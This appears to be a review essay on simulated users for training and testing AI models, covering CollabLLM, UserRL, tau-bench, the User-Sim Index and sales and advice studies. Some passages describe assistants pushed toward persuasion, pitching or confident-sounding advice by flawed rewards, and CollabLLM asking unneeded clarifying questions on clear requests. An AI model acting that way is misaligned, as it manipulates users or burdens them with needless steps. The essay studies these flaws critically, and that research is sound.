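Wu and colleagues collected 216,000 responses from 26,000 people, including book reviews, political comments and business emails. They trained HumanLM on part of the data and tested it on another part. A judge graded how well the generated responses captured the key points of the real ones. HumanLM beat the best alternative on each kind of data by 16.3% on average, although its average score was only 13 out of 100. On conversations with AI assistants, the data that matters most for training them, HumanLM scored 6.1, ordinary GRPO scored 5.8, and UserLM-8b scored 2.5 despite its natural-sounding messages.

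In one study, 111 participants each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with three simulated versions. They picked HumanLM's version as the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Stance is a closer proxy for uptake than wording is. If the engineer in the shipping example answers a warning with "ok, noted," a useful simulator has to distinguish agreement from polite dismissal. But HumanLM's judge infers the stance from the written response, and the data contain no record of what the person then did. Wu and colleagues also did not train an assistant with HumanLM, so it has no reward design of its own for advice.

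### Replies that pass for real

Imitation and HumanLM both measure a simulator against the one reply that a person happened to write. Wang and colleagues point out that the same person could have said many other things. Their method, Turing-RL, borrows from the Turing test, in which a machine passes if an evaluator cannot tell it from a human. An LLM judge sees the person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one of them real. It gives a score s from 1, for near certainty that the person wrote the real one, to 7, for near certainty that the person wrote the generated one. The reward is

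r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, when the judge can't tell which reply is human, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or above earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because when a reply looks much more human than a real person's, the score is probably due to a weakness in the judge, as they had seen in early experiments.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. People chose Turing-RL's reply over the real one 57% of the time on chat conversations and 50% on Reddit discussions. The fine-tuned model from which training started scored 49% and 41%, respectively. Turing-RL is convincing, but a perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% may reflect the exaggeration that the cap was meant to prevent. People could hardly tell the starting model's chat replies from real ones, so the chat test has little power to show that the training made the model more realistic.

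In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the judge give a written critique as well as a score. They argue that a score of 0.6 doesn't show that a simulated user was too polite, or how to fix it. Their model, Ditto, writes a draft, receives the score and critique, and then writes a second version using the critique. GRPO compares drafts and revisions in one group, so that the model learns to produce the better version without a critique. A further update trains it to make good use of critiques. After training, it needs no feedback.

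Across ten tests of human-like behavior, Ditto averaged 0.726, against 0.533 for the untrained model and 0.663 for GPT-5.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning on scores alone (plain GRPO) reached 0.678, so it accounted for about three quarters of the improvement and the critiques added the rest. The critiques also made the model better at keeping secrets, while plain GRPO made it worse. That could matter for a simulated patient who should not volunteer every symptom.

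One of the ten tests does score decisions, by having the model say what characters chose at turning points in 388 novels. Ditto got 80% right, compared with 69% for plain GRPO and 87% for GPT-5.4. However, novelists made these choices for their characters, and no adviser was involved. Like HumanLM and Turing-RL, Ditto trains the simulated person, so a developer would still have to choose a reward for the assistant.

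### Plausible replies and correct odds

For simulated uptake, a simulator must get the odds of each response right, and rewarding plausible replies does not teach it to. Take the engineer who, without advice, would ship with probability 0.6. Let q be the probability of shipping in the simulator. Fine-tuning on real choices maximizes

0.6 × log q + 0.4 × log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.6, the true value. Reinforcement learning with a judge maximizes

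q × R(ship) + (1 − q) × R(wait)

where R is the average reward for each response. This is a straight line in q, so unless the two rewards are equal, the best value is 0 or 1. A judge that finds the commoner response more convincing will push the simulator toward giving that response every time.

A simulator that always gives the more common response can greatly distort the measured value of advice. The warning in the earlier example lowered the probability of shipping from 0.6 to 0.3 and was worth 0.18. With this simulator, the user would always ship without the warning and always wait with it, so the warning would appear to be worth 0.6. A milder warning that lowered the probability from 0.6 to 0.55 would appear to be worth nothing. An assistant trained on this reward would get credit only for advice that changes which response is more common.

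How far this happens in practice depends on how long training runs, since all these simulators start from models with some variety. Tests that grade one reply at a time would miss it, because each reply would look reasonable. The response model that Shu and colleagues fitted to recorded decisions avoids the problem by predicting the probability itself.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

Naous later worked with other coauthors on the simulator that rates the assistant from 1 to 5. Besides the rating, it generates the user's private thoughts, whether the assistant followed the instruction, whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neither, and a few words of feedback. Like UserLM-8b, it is trained to maximize likelihood, but for these notes as well as the message that follows them.

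Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro supply the notes for training, and it labeled 14% of real users' reactions as criticism, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral. Most of the ratings are therefore guesses about people who gave no sign of being pleased or displeased. The correlation between the simulator's ratings and those of real people stayed near 0.4 whether the simulator had 4, 12 or 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the guessed labels limit how closely the ratings can match.

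The simulated user's two jobs, writing realistic messages and criticizing when real users did, also conflicted. A version that wrote only ratings was the best at timing its criticism, but its messages were the least realistic. Adding thoughts and feedback made the messages more realistic but the criticism somewhat less well timed.

In this project, Naous and colleagues did train an assistant, using the simulated-satisfaction design. Before training, a small model met 28.8% of the requirements on a set of checklists. After training, it met between 39.8% and 41.4%, depending on which of five combinations of simulator and reward they used. The best result came from the new simulator's own ratings, and the worst from a role-playing simulator with a separate judge. On this test, training with any of the five combinations helped far more than choosing the best one. But the test graded a single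 response to each request, so it would barely measure skills that show only over several turns, and it involved no decision by a user.

### CollabLLM's training loop

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people write documents, program and solve mathematics problems. Suppose a user wants a function that splits a text file into words, and the assistant could reply in two ways. In reply A, it immediately writes code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, without asking whether the user wants this. In reply B, it asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors.

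1. The assistant produces several replies to the same conversation, such as A and B.
2. A simulated user answers each reply, and the two continue for up to two more turns. The system does this three times per reply.
3. A formula scores each of these short conversations.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the reply's reward, and an update makes higher-scoring replies more probable.

For the update, Wu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization in one version and, in another, direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

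A judge that saw only the two replies scored A higher, since it looked more complete. Testing the code gave both replies zero, because A's code was wrong and B didn't contain any yet. Simulating the rest of the conversation gave B the higher reward, because the answers to B's questions led to a correct program.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user, following a prompt that tells it to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and mention personal preferences. For a writing task, it also receives a finished article that represents what the user wants. Real writers seldom have such an article in mind, and training with a simulated user that has a fixed target cannot teach an assistant to help people who are still working out what they want.

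The score for a conversation has three terms:

R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S compares the final product with a reference, using BLEU (a measure of overlapping word sequences) for documents, the share of programs that pass their tests for code, and whether the answer is correct for mathematics. The middle term penalizes length, with λ set at 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for the other tasks. J is an LLM judge's grade, from 0 to 1, for how interactive the assistant was.

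Putting the published test averages into this formula gives a rough idea of which term matters most. The table shows how much each term contributed to the improvement from the untrained model to the version trained online with preference pairs.

| Task | Better final product | Shorter conversation | More interactive, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.46 |
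| Code | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Mathematics | +0.06 | 0 | +0.16 |

The mathematics conversations also got shorter, but they stayed above 2,000 tokens, the point where the length penalty stops growing. These figures are approximate because the averages cover whole conversations, while the scores used in training come from shorter ones. Even so, the judge's interactivity score accounts for well over half of the gain on every task.

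CollabLLM combines a checked outcome with an LLM judge, and the judge seems to have had more influence. The check evaluates the document or program that the assistant produced, not whether the user made a good choice.

There is some sign that rewarding interactivity led the model to ask more unnecessary questions. When Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

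### What real users thought of CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of fiction with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or CollabLLM. Participants exchanged at least eight messages with their assistant and rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

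The main results are a 17.6% increase in satisfaction and a 10.4% reduction in time compared with the original model. The 17.6% appears to be the difference between the share of users who rated their document "very good" with CollabLLM (56.9%) and with the original model (39.3%). The average ratings were much closer. *CollabLLM*, Microsoft's own account of the project, reports an advantage over the best alternative of 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the conversation, and a saving of 129 seconds.

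This is still evidence that training an assistant with a role-playing simulator can carry over to its work with people. One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of," which is a large part of what good advice does. Others complained that it asked for information they had already given. But the participants graded their own documents, and no independent reader checked them. A story also can't be tested the way a payment page can, so the study measured satisfaction and time and did not score a decision.

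### How to divide the credit for a conversation

CollabLLM rewards one reply at a time by looking ahead. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on whole conversations of up to 16 turns and compared ways of dividing credit among the turns. Its eight practice environments include a travel-booking task and a guessing game in which the simulated user thinks of a person or object. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on five of the environments, and the other three were used only for testing.

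Many useful turns receive no direct reward. In the guessing game, a question that rules out half the possibilities scores 0, and only the correct guess scores 1. Training collapsed when Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own reward, so they tried giving every turn equal credit, giving each turn a share of the rewards that came after it, and rescaling the rewards so that even turns that scored 0 received some credit.

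They also compared two scores for the whole conversation. One adds up the rewards. The other first multiplies each reward by 0.8 for every turn before it, so that early success counts for more.

| Credit for each turn | Score for the conversation | 8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Share of later rewards | Discounted | 0.554 | 0.490 |
| Rescaled | Discounted | 0.534 | 0.515 |
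| Equal | Plain sum | 0.508 | 0.466 |

The choice of conversation-level score mattered more than the choice of turn-level method. With equal credit for every turn, discounting raised the average result by about 0.06 for both models. The differences among turn-level methods were smaller, and their ranking changed between the two model sizes. Discounting probably helps because GRPO learns from score differences within a group of rollouts. If one rollout guesses correctly on turn 3 and another on turn 12, a plain sum gives both a score of 1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them, whereas discounting gives them 0.64 and 0.09.

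The choice of simulated user had a smaller effect. Qian and colleagues mostly trained with Qwen3-32B, an open model, because one run needed about 4 million replies from the simulated user and a commercial model would have cost too much. Training with GPT-4o generally gave better results. But GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, so the assistants trained with it may have benefited from practicing with the same model. Assistants trained with Qwen3-32B still did well when GPT-4o played the user, though this only shows transfer from one language model to another.

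In a small test, five doctoral students took GPT-4o's place in two of the games. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate in the guessing game rose from 56% to 78%. The students were told not to give away answers, but they sometimes offered hints where GPT-4o said only yes, no or maybe. The assistant could evidently use hints, and the comparison provides little evidence about whether the simulated user was accurate.

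Most of UserRL's environments score the assistant by checking outcomes, and a few use an LLM judge. Even where the task resembles a decision, the score is usually for the assistant's own choice. In the travel environment, the assistant gets 0.2 for drawing out a preference and 1.0 for selecting the best option.

The exception is a persuasion environment, where the simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial statement and the assistant argues against it. After each argument, the simulated user reports its position on a seven-point scale, and the reward is the number of steps it has moved toward strong disagreement, divided by six. The best 8-billion-parameter setup moved the simulated user about three steps, and GPT-4o moved it just over two.

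This is the closest any of these systems comes to rewarding simulated uptake, but it leaves out the outcome score u, so the assistant gets the same reward whether the new position is right or wrong. Training for persuasion alone would push users toward following all of the assistant's advice, even though discerning users made better decisions in the earlier example.

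## How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulated user can resemble a real one in how it writes (conversational fidelity) and in what it decides and how readily it changes its mind (decision fidelity). Simulated uptake depends almost entirely on decision fidelity, because the value of advice depends on how likely people are to take each action with and without it. A simulator could reproduce an engineer's "ok, noted" perfectly and still be useless if it then shipped the payment fix every time.

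Matching how often people make each choice isn't enough either. Suppose half of engineers get a warning, and they ship with probability 0.3 if warned and 0.6 if not. Overall, 45% ship. A simulated engineer that shipped with probability 0.45 whether or not it was warned would match that figure, but the warning would appear useless.

Most measures of simulated users nonetheless concern writing. Public collections hold a million or more conversations, but they seldom record what people did afterwards.

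### Putting people in the simulated customer's place

Tau-bench, released in 2024, is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent works for an airline or a shop and has a database, tools for changing it and company policies to follow. A language model plays the customer and is instructed, for example, to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. When the conversation ends, an automatic check compares the database with the expected result and gives a score of 1 or 0.

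Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the tasks, the agent and the check but had people play the customer. They recruited 451 US adults in three separate groups, each covering the same 165 tasks, then reran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

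The transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and ZIP code, couldn't identify the order, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation," while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong trip. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's. Lin and Tomlin list excessive helpfulness as a defect, and in this test it probably made the agent look more capable than it was.

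To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behavior: communication style, how the user gives out information, how the user seeks clarification, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. Each of these four is an average over several simple counts, such as words per message or the share of messages with a polite expression. For a count with value M among simulated users and H among people, the score is

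2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o's 49.0% on politeness against 15.3% for people gives a score of about 48. Equal values give 100.

The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference between the two rates at each level, and average the differences. The sixth score compares how simulated users and people rate the agent in a survey after the conversation. It is 100 minus the average distance between their ratings, with that distance expressed as a percentage of the scale.

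| Part of the index | People compared with one another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Seeking clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reacting to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
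| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, scoring 76.0 on the index, 16.7 points below people. About seven of those points come from communication style, which is measured by eight counts, including how often a message contains a dash. Less than one point comes from the agent's success rate. GPT-4o wrote even less like a customer, but the agent's success rate with it differed from the human figures only slightly more than two groups of people differed from each other. The index therefore underrates GPT-4o for a developer who cares about results rather than style.

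The 97.4 for people's survey ratings also looks too high. The questions offered three to five options, so that score would mean that people who had separate conversations with the agent chose the same option more than nine times in ten. Even if people agreed no better than the models did, their index would be about 89, so the ranking would stay the same.

### Generous ratings and a stubborn check

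Simulated users rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Overrating every reply equally would cancel out in training, but these averages don't show whether the simulated user overrated some kinds of reply more than others.

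The automatic check's scores also often differed from people's judgments. The people playing the customer considered 70.6% of the conversations it scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. These disagreements are a reason to be cautious about verifiable rewards in general, but they don't establish whether the check or the people were right. A customer can leave satisfied without knowing that the agent recorded the wrong thing, and other researchers have found errors in tau-bench's tasks and scoring.

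Even a sound grader can produce misleading scores if it doesn't run on every attempt. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public leaderboards, including the one for tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench. On an airline customer-service test, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so the leaderboard recorded about half its attempts as failures without grading them. Grading those attempts closed the gap.

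### Whether better models make better users

More capable models did not reliably score higher on the index. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's score with its standing on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that scores rose consistently with standing only among OpenAI's GPT models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 66.0, below the smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Most of the models trained to behave like people did even worse. HumanLM scored 46.9, and UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The agent also succeeded less often with these trained models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to follow instructions for complex roles rather than to greater realism. The study predates today's leading models, so it doesn't show how they would do.

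Prompting a simulated user to behave more like a person made the overall match worse in one test. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the use of dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with less than 2% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with human users.

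### What simple code can score

A program could score well on the index without processing the conversation at all, because the behavioral scores compare averages over all conversations. For example, a script that adds "please" to a random 15% of its messages gets the full score for politeness. A script that handled the other counts in the same way could even outscore people, who average 91.7 on the four dimensions, because the three groups differed from one another and a script can be set to values between theirs.

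A simulator that gives the same survey answer every time can also score well, even though its unchanging ratings would be useless as a reward. Suppose that on a five-point question 20% of people answer 3, 50% answer 4 and 30% answer 5. A simulator that always answers 4 is off by half a point on average, or 12.5% of the scale, so it scores 87.5. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, had the best survey score of the simulators, at 78.3.

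A simulator could score high on the overall index even if it matched real users poorly on task outcomes. Suppose a script scored 95 on each behavioral part and 78 on the survey, but the agent never completed a task with it. Its outcome score would be about 36, because the agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. Its index would still be about 82, well above the best language model's.

A high index therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic. The finding about more capable models is also weaker, because it relies on rankings by that index. Reporting the index's components separately, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, would not help much, because a script can match those too.

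Low scores on the index are more informative than high ones. A simulator that is polite three times as often as people does differ from them, but a high score doesn't establish that a simulator is good. A developer who trained a simulator to raise its score might end up with something like the script. In the direct comparisons, which don't depend on the index, the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, and GPT-5.1 gave inflated ratings.

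### Customers who were free to say no

Zhou and colleagues gave both the people and the models their goals. A customer told to book a flight never really decides whether to fly. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that tau-bench's simulated user can end the conversation only when it has met its goal, so it cannot refuse.

Chen studied customers who could refuse. The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a match for an adult child. Payment records show that 793 bought. At three points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the real exchange so far, along with facts about the parent such as occupation and income, and asked for the parent's next message. A second model then labeled both the real message and the simulated one on a scale:

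| Label | Resisting | Exploring | Engaging | Considering | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The difference between the two scores measures how much more interested the simulated customer is than the real one. Across 374 conversations with Claude as the simulator, it averaged +0.40 for customers who did not end up buying and +0.09 for those who did. Non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones, and were considering buying in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. In one conversation, the real parent wrote "Busy," while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. A DeepSeek model simulating the customer produced nearly the same pattern.

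Chen concludes that simulators reproduce buyers almost exactly but fail on people who leave without buying. However, the share of considering messages also rose among buyers, from 33.7% to 46.6%, and the average stayed near zero only because other changes offset that rise.

A deeper problem is that Chen wants the simulator to match buyers and non-buyers separately, although it can't distinguish them in advance. At some point in a conversation, half of customers might have privately lost interest. They reply "Busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and buy. A simulator with perfect odds would give each reply half the time, so its replies would show too much interest compared with the non-buyers' and too little compared with the buyers'. No simulator could avoid this mismatch without advance information about the outcome, and simulated uptake doesn't require it to, because the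 probabilities in the value formula are averages over whatever the tool can't observe.

This changes the meaning of Chen's most discouraging result. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient, the error fell to +0.10 for non-buyers and became −0.19 for buyers. Chen says the prompt moved the error from one group to the other, and takes this as proof that prompting cannot fix the problem. But a simulator with good odds would show the same pattern. About half of Chen's sample were buyers, but only 28% of all customers bought. Weighted by the real proportions, the average error drops from about +0.31 to about +0.02. Averages can hide errors, as the index shows, but the prompt may have worked better than Chen thought.

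Another of Chen's comparisons is not open to this criticism and matters more for training. It groups customers' messages by what the agent had just done, which the simulator could see.

| What the agent had just done | Real customers considering | Simulated customers considering |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Pitched the service | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Pushed for a decision | 41.4% | 52.1% |
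| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |

These errors vary by move, so they would not cancel out in training. A sales agent that practiced on this simulator would learn to pitch, because the simulator overstates the interest gained from a pitch by 30 points and from a neutral question by only about one. An advisory tool could learn to press its recommendations for the same reason. Chen made this comparison only with the original prompt, so it is unknown whether giving simulated users permission to be uninterested would also have corrected their response to pitches.

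The study has other limits. It covers one service with unusual customers, and language models assigned the labels, though the contrast between buyers and non-buyers held when Chen switched to a labeling model from another company. The simulated parents also never decided whether to pay. They wrote one message at a time, and the study compares the interest those messages expressed.

*BehaviorBench* (Heinecke, 2026) tested models on records from public prediction markets, where people bet on future events, covering 2,000 accounts and nearly 1.5 million trades. The models had to predict people's beliefs, measured by their final position and confidence on a question, as well as the direction and size of their individual trades. Information about a person's past behavior improved predictions of beliefs more consistently than predictions of trades. This suggests that a simulator could learn what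 someone thinks and still predict their actions poorly, although these bettors weren't responding to an adviser.

### Predicting a change of mind

Advice usually works by telling people something that might change their minds. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict such changes in particular people. It asked 54 participants about universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras and denser housing. Each participant filled in a questionnaire rating their support and the reasons for it, then talked through their views with an interviewing chatbot. The questionnaire also posed new situations, such as keeping surveillance footage for only two days, and asked for fresh ratings.

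A model used the interview to predict how the person would answer questions. Some questions were about beliefs the person already held, such as whether more accurate technology would make them more favorable to cameras, and others were about the new situations. Li and colleagues asked some participants the same questions again two weeks later to see how consistent people are.

| Answers from | Present beliefs | New situations |
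|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The most common answer every time | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The best model on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The columns are scored differently, since an answer about a new situation counts as right if it is close enough, so it is fairer to compare models within a column than across columns. On present beliefs, the best model closed about 62% of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. On new situations, it closed about 38%. Several models, including GPT-5-mini, were no more accurate on new situations than the most common answer, although their errors were much smaller. The human figures come from only 13 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

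The models used what people had told them. GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations was 39.8% without the interview and 39.3% with somebody else's. But the participant's own interview on a different topic raised it only to 44.6%, so the model seems to have picked up the participant's views on an issue rather than their way of thinking. Longer interviews slightly improved accuracy on present beliefs and barely improved it on new situations.

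The models had the most trouble predicting whether a person would change their mind at all, and they leaned toward predicting no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o's accuracy at recognizing a change was 49.4%, but once it had recognized one, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time.

Chen's simulated customers had the opposite fault, warming to the service too easily. One task is to forecast a person's ratings and the other is to speak as a customer, where a model's tendency to be agreeable in conversation matters more. Both faults damage training. A simulated engineer who never changes course gives every warning the same score, so the tool learns nothing. One who gives way to any confident message teaches the tool to sound confident. A developer can't correct for both by making simulated users generally more stubborn or more open.

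HugAgent also differs from real advice-giving because its situations were hypothetical and came from a questionnaire, and participants reported their own opinions without having to act on them. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on another study with a similar problem, in which "digital twins," models built to answer as particular people, did not yet reproduce those people's views.

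### Matching the variety of real users

A simulator might reproduce a population without copying any one person, by matching the proportion of users who explain everything at once and the proportion who give a few words and wait. Comparing averages can't test for this. Suppose half of real users are always polite and half never are. A simulator in which every user is polite half the time would match the average, but none of its users would be realistic.

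*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead compares whole distributions of real and simulated user behavior. A language model describes how the user behaves in each conversation, including how they make requests, respond to answers and supply background. Software converts each description into a list of numbers and sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters of similar behavior. The researchers then compare the share of real conversations that fall in each cluster with the share of simulated ones that do, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical. To check the clusters, they showed 15 people three descriptions at a time, two from the same cluster, and the participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time.

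| Users | Divergence from real users, coding | Divergence from real users, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

All 24 simulators were far from matching real users, though the gap may be a little smaller than the table shows. The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and people behave differently with different assistants.

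The two trained simulators' rankings here are almost the reverse of their rankings on the User-Sim Index. HumanLM, which scored 46.9 on the index, nearly ties for first place on coding, and UserLM-8b has the lowest divergence on writing. UserLM-8b was trained on the same collection of conversations that supplied the test, which probably improves its result. But the tests also measure different things. Tau-bench requires a simulated customer to keep track of names, order numbers and instructions, while this test measures how closely simulators behave like the typical range of chatbot users. Because "realistic" has no single meaning, a developer can't choose a simulator from one overall ranking. General ability helped somewhat, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of most others, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better than one with 70 billion.

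Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave much alike, but a few differ. A mixture of two simulators with complementary habits was closer to real users than either was alone, and it needed no new training. Realsim, a related tool from Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), compares real and simulated conversations as distributions along eight dimensions. Developers could use either method to find which kinds of user are missing from their simulations. Neither method measures what users decide, so a mixture that matches the variety in how real users talk could still respond differently from them to a warning.

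### Better descriptions and better data

How closely a simulator matches a real person also depends on the description it is given. Developers often supply only a goal, or a few facts such as age and occupation, and the model fills in the rest with generic behavior. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, try to write better descriptions. Each description separates the task from the person's habits, so a developer can give the same simulated person a new task.

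A model reads a real conversation and writes a description of the user. A simulator acts on that description in a new conversation, and a judge compares the result with the original and explains what the description left out. The model then revises the description. An independent judge model scored how closely the simulated conversations matched the originals, from 1 to 10, on 700 conversations. The average rose from 3.41 for the first description to 4.93 after one revision and 6.10 after ten. UserRepGen-4B, a small model trained to write the improved descriptions directly, produced descriptions that led to more faithful simulations than GPT-5.5's did.

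The gain is large, but the revisions use the same conversation that the simulator is trying to reproduce. An adviser in training needs to know how someone would respond to advice they have not yet heard. Mehri and colleagues report that the descriptions also improved likeness on unseen tasks, which is closer to what the adviser needs. However, the likeness score still comes from a language model comparing conversations, and two of the seven sets of conversations were simulated.

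Google Research's *ConvApparel* addresses unfamiliar advice more directly. It argues that a realistic simulator must do more than reproduce the behavior in its training data. Its 4,146 conversations, in which people shopped for clothes with either a good or a bad recommender, let researchers check whether a simulator also responds realistically to a recommender it wasn't built on. Advisory tools need this kind of test because training changes the advice they give. The response model that Shu and colleagues fitted to real decisions became too optimistic once a language model had trained against it.

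Data on what people decide can improve a simulator's predictions of their decisions. *ChatBench* covers 396 questions, with answers from people alone, from AI alone, and from people who had talked to an AI, including 7,336 conversations. The AI's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people would be with its help. Training a simulator on part of this data raised the correlation between its estimates and people's real accuracy by more than 20 points on questions it had not seen. This correlation is a better target than any measure of style because it depends on predicting whether people end up with the right answer. But it is measured across different questions, so a simulator could do well by learning which questions people find hard. A simulator used to train an adviser would have to predict which of two replies to the same question leaves more people with the right answer.

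## Whether training against simulated users helps real people

An assistant can learn useful things from a simulated user that differs from real people in many ways, or nothing useful from one that writes just as they do. The direct test of a simulator is therefore to train an assistant with it and then have real people use that assistant.

Researchers can run this test by asking people which assistant they prefer or by scoring the decisions people make after using it, and the two measures can give different results. The engineer with the payment fix could prefer a reassuring review to an accurate one, and then ship a fix that still charges customers twice. Preferences are much easier to collect, and the most careful comparison of simulated users relies on them. Some earlier work avoided the choice by using video games, which keep score automatically.

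### Practice partners in two video games

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns them 20 points.

By then, programs had done well against human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft after training against other programs, often past versions of themselves. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this worked because those games are competitive. A program trained to face a perfect opponent can only gain when the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, a program trained to work with a perfect partner can do badly when the partner does something else. In one of their small examples, a program that would score 8 points with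 a perfect partner scores 1 instead, the worst possible result.

To get a more realistic partner, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a practice model, which predicts a player's next move, and the other half to train a separate test model. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with the practice model as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent with copies of itself and another within a population of agents that practiced together.

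When paired with the test model, the two agents that had never trained with a humanlike partner scored far lower than they did with agents like themselves. They struggled to match even a program that imitated human play. The agent that had trained with the practice model did much better.

Then 60 people played in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the practice model beat both alternatives in three kitchens and did about as well as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation.

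Carroll and colleagues think the advantage shrank because people adapt. Agents trained without a human model kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way, and people learned to move. The test model could not learn, so it did worse than people did with a rigid teammate. The simulated customers in tau-bench made an agent look better than it was with people, whereas these simulated cooks made badly prepared agents look worse. A developer therefore can't correct for simulation by lowering every result by the same amount.

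The practice model was crude and predicted real players much less well than it predicted the test model. Training with it still helped, which suggests that an imperfect simulator can be useful. But the model's errors did more damage when an agent relied more heavily on its exact predictions. When Carroll and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with a planner that calculated near-optimal moves for playing with the practice model, the planner got stuck in loops with the test model.

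*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible structures it is, so it has to infer the goal from the person's actions. The paper extends the method behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with a network that predicts the person's actions and goal, and trains the assistant with models of human builders. In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a building.

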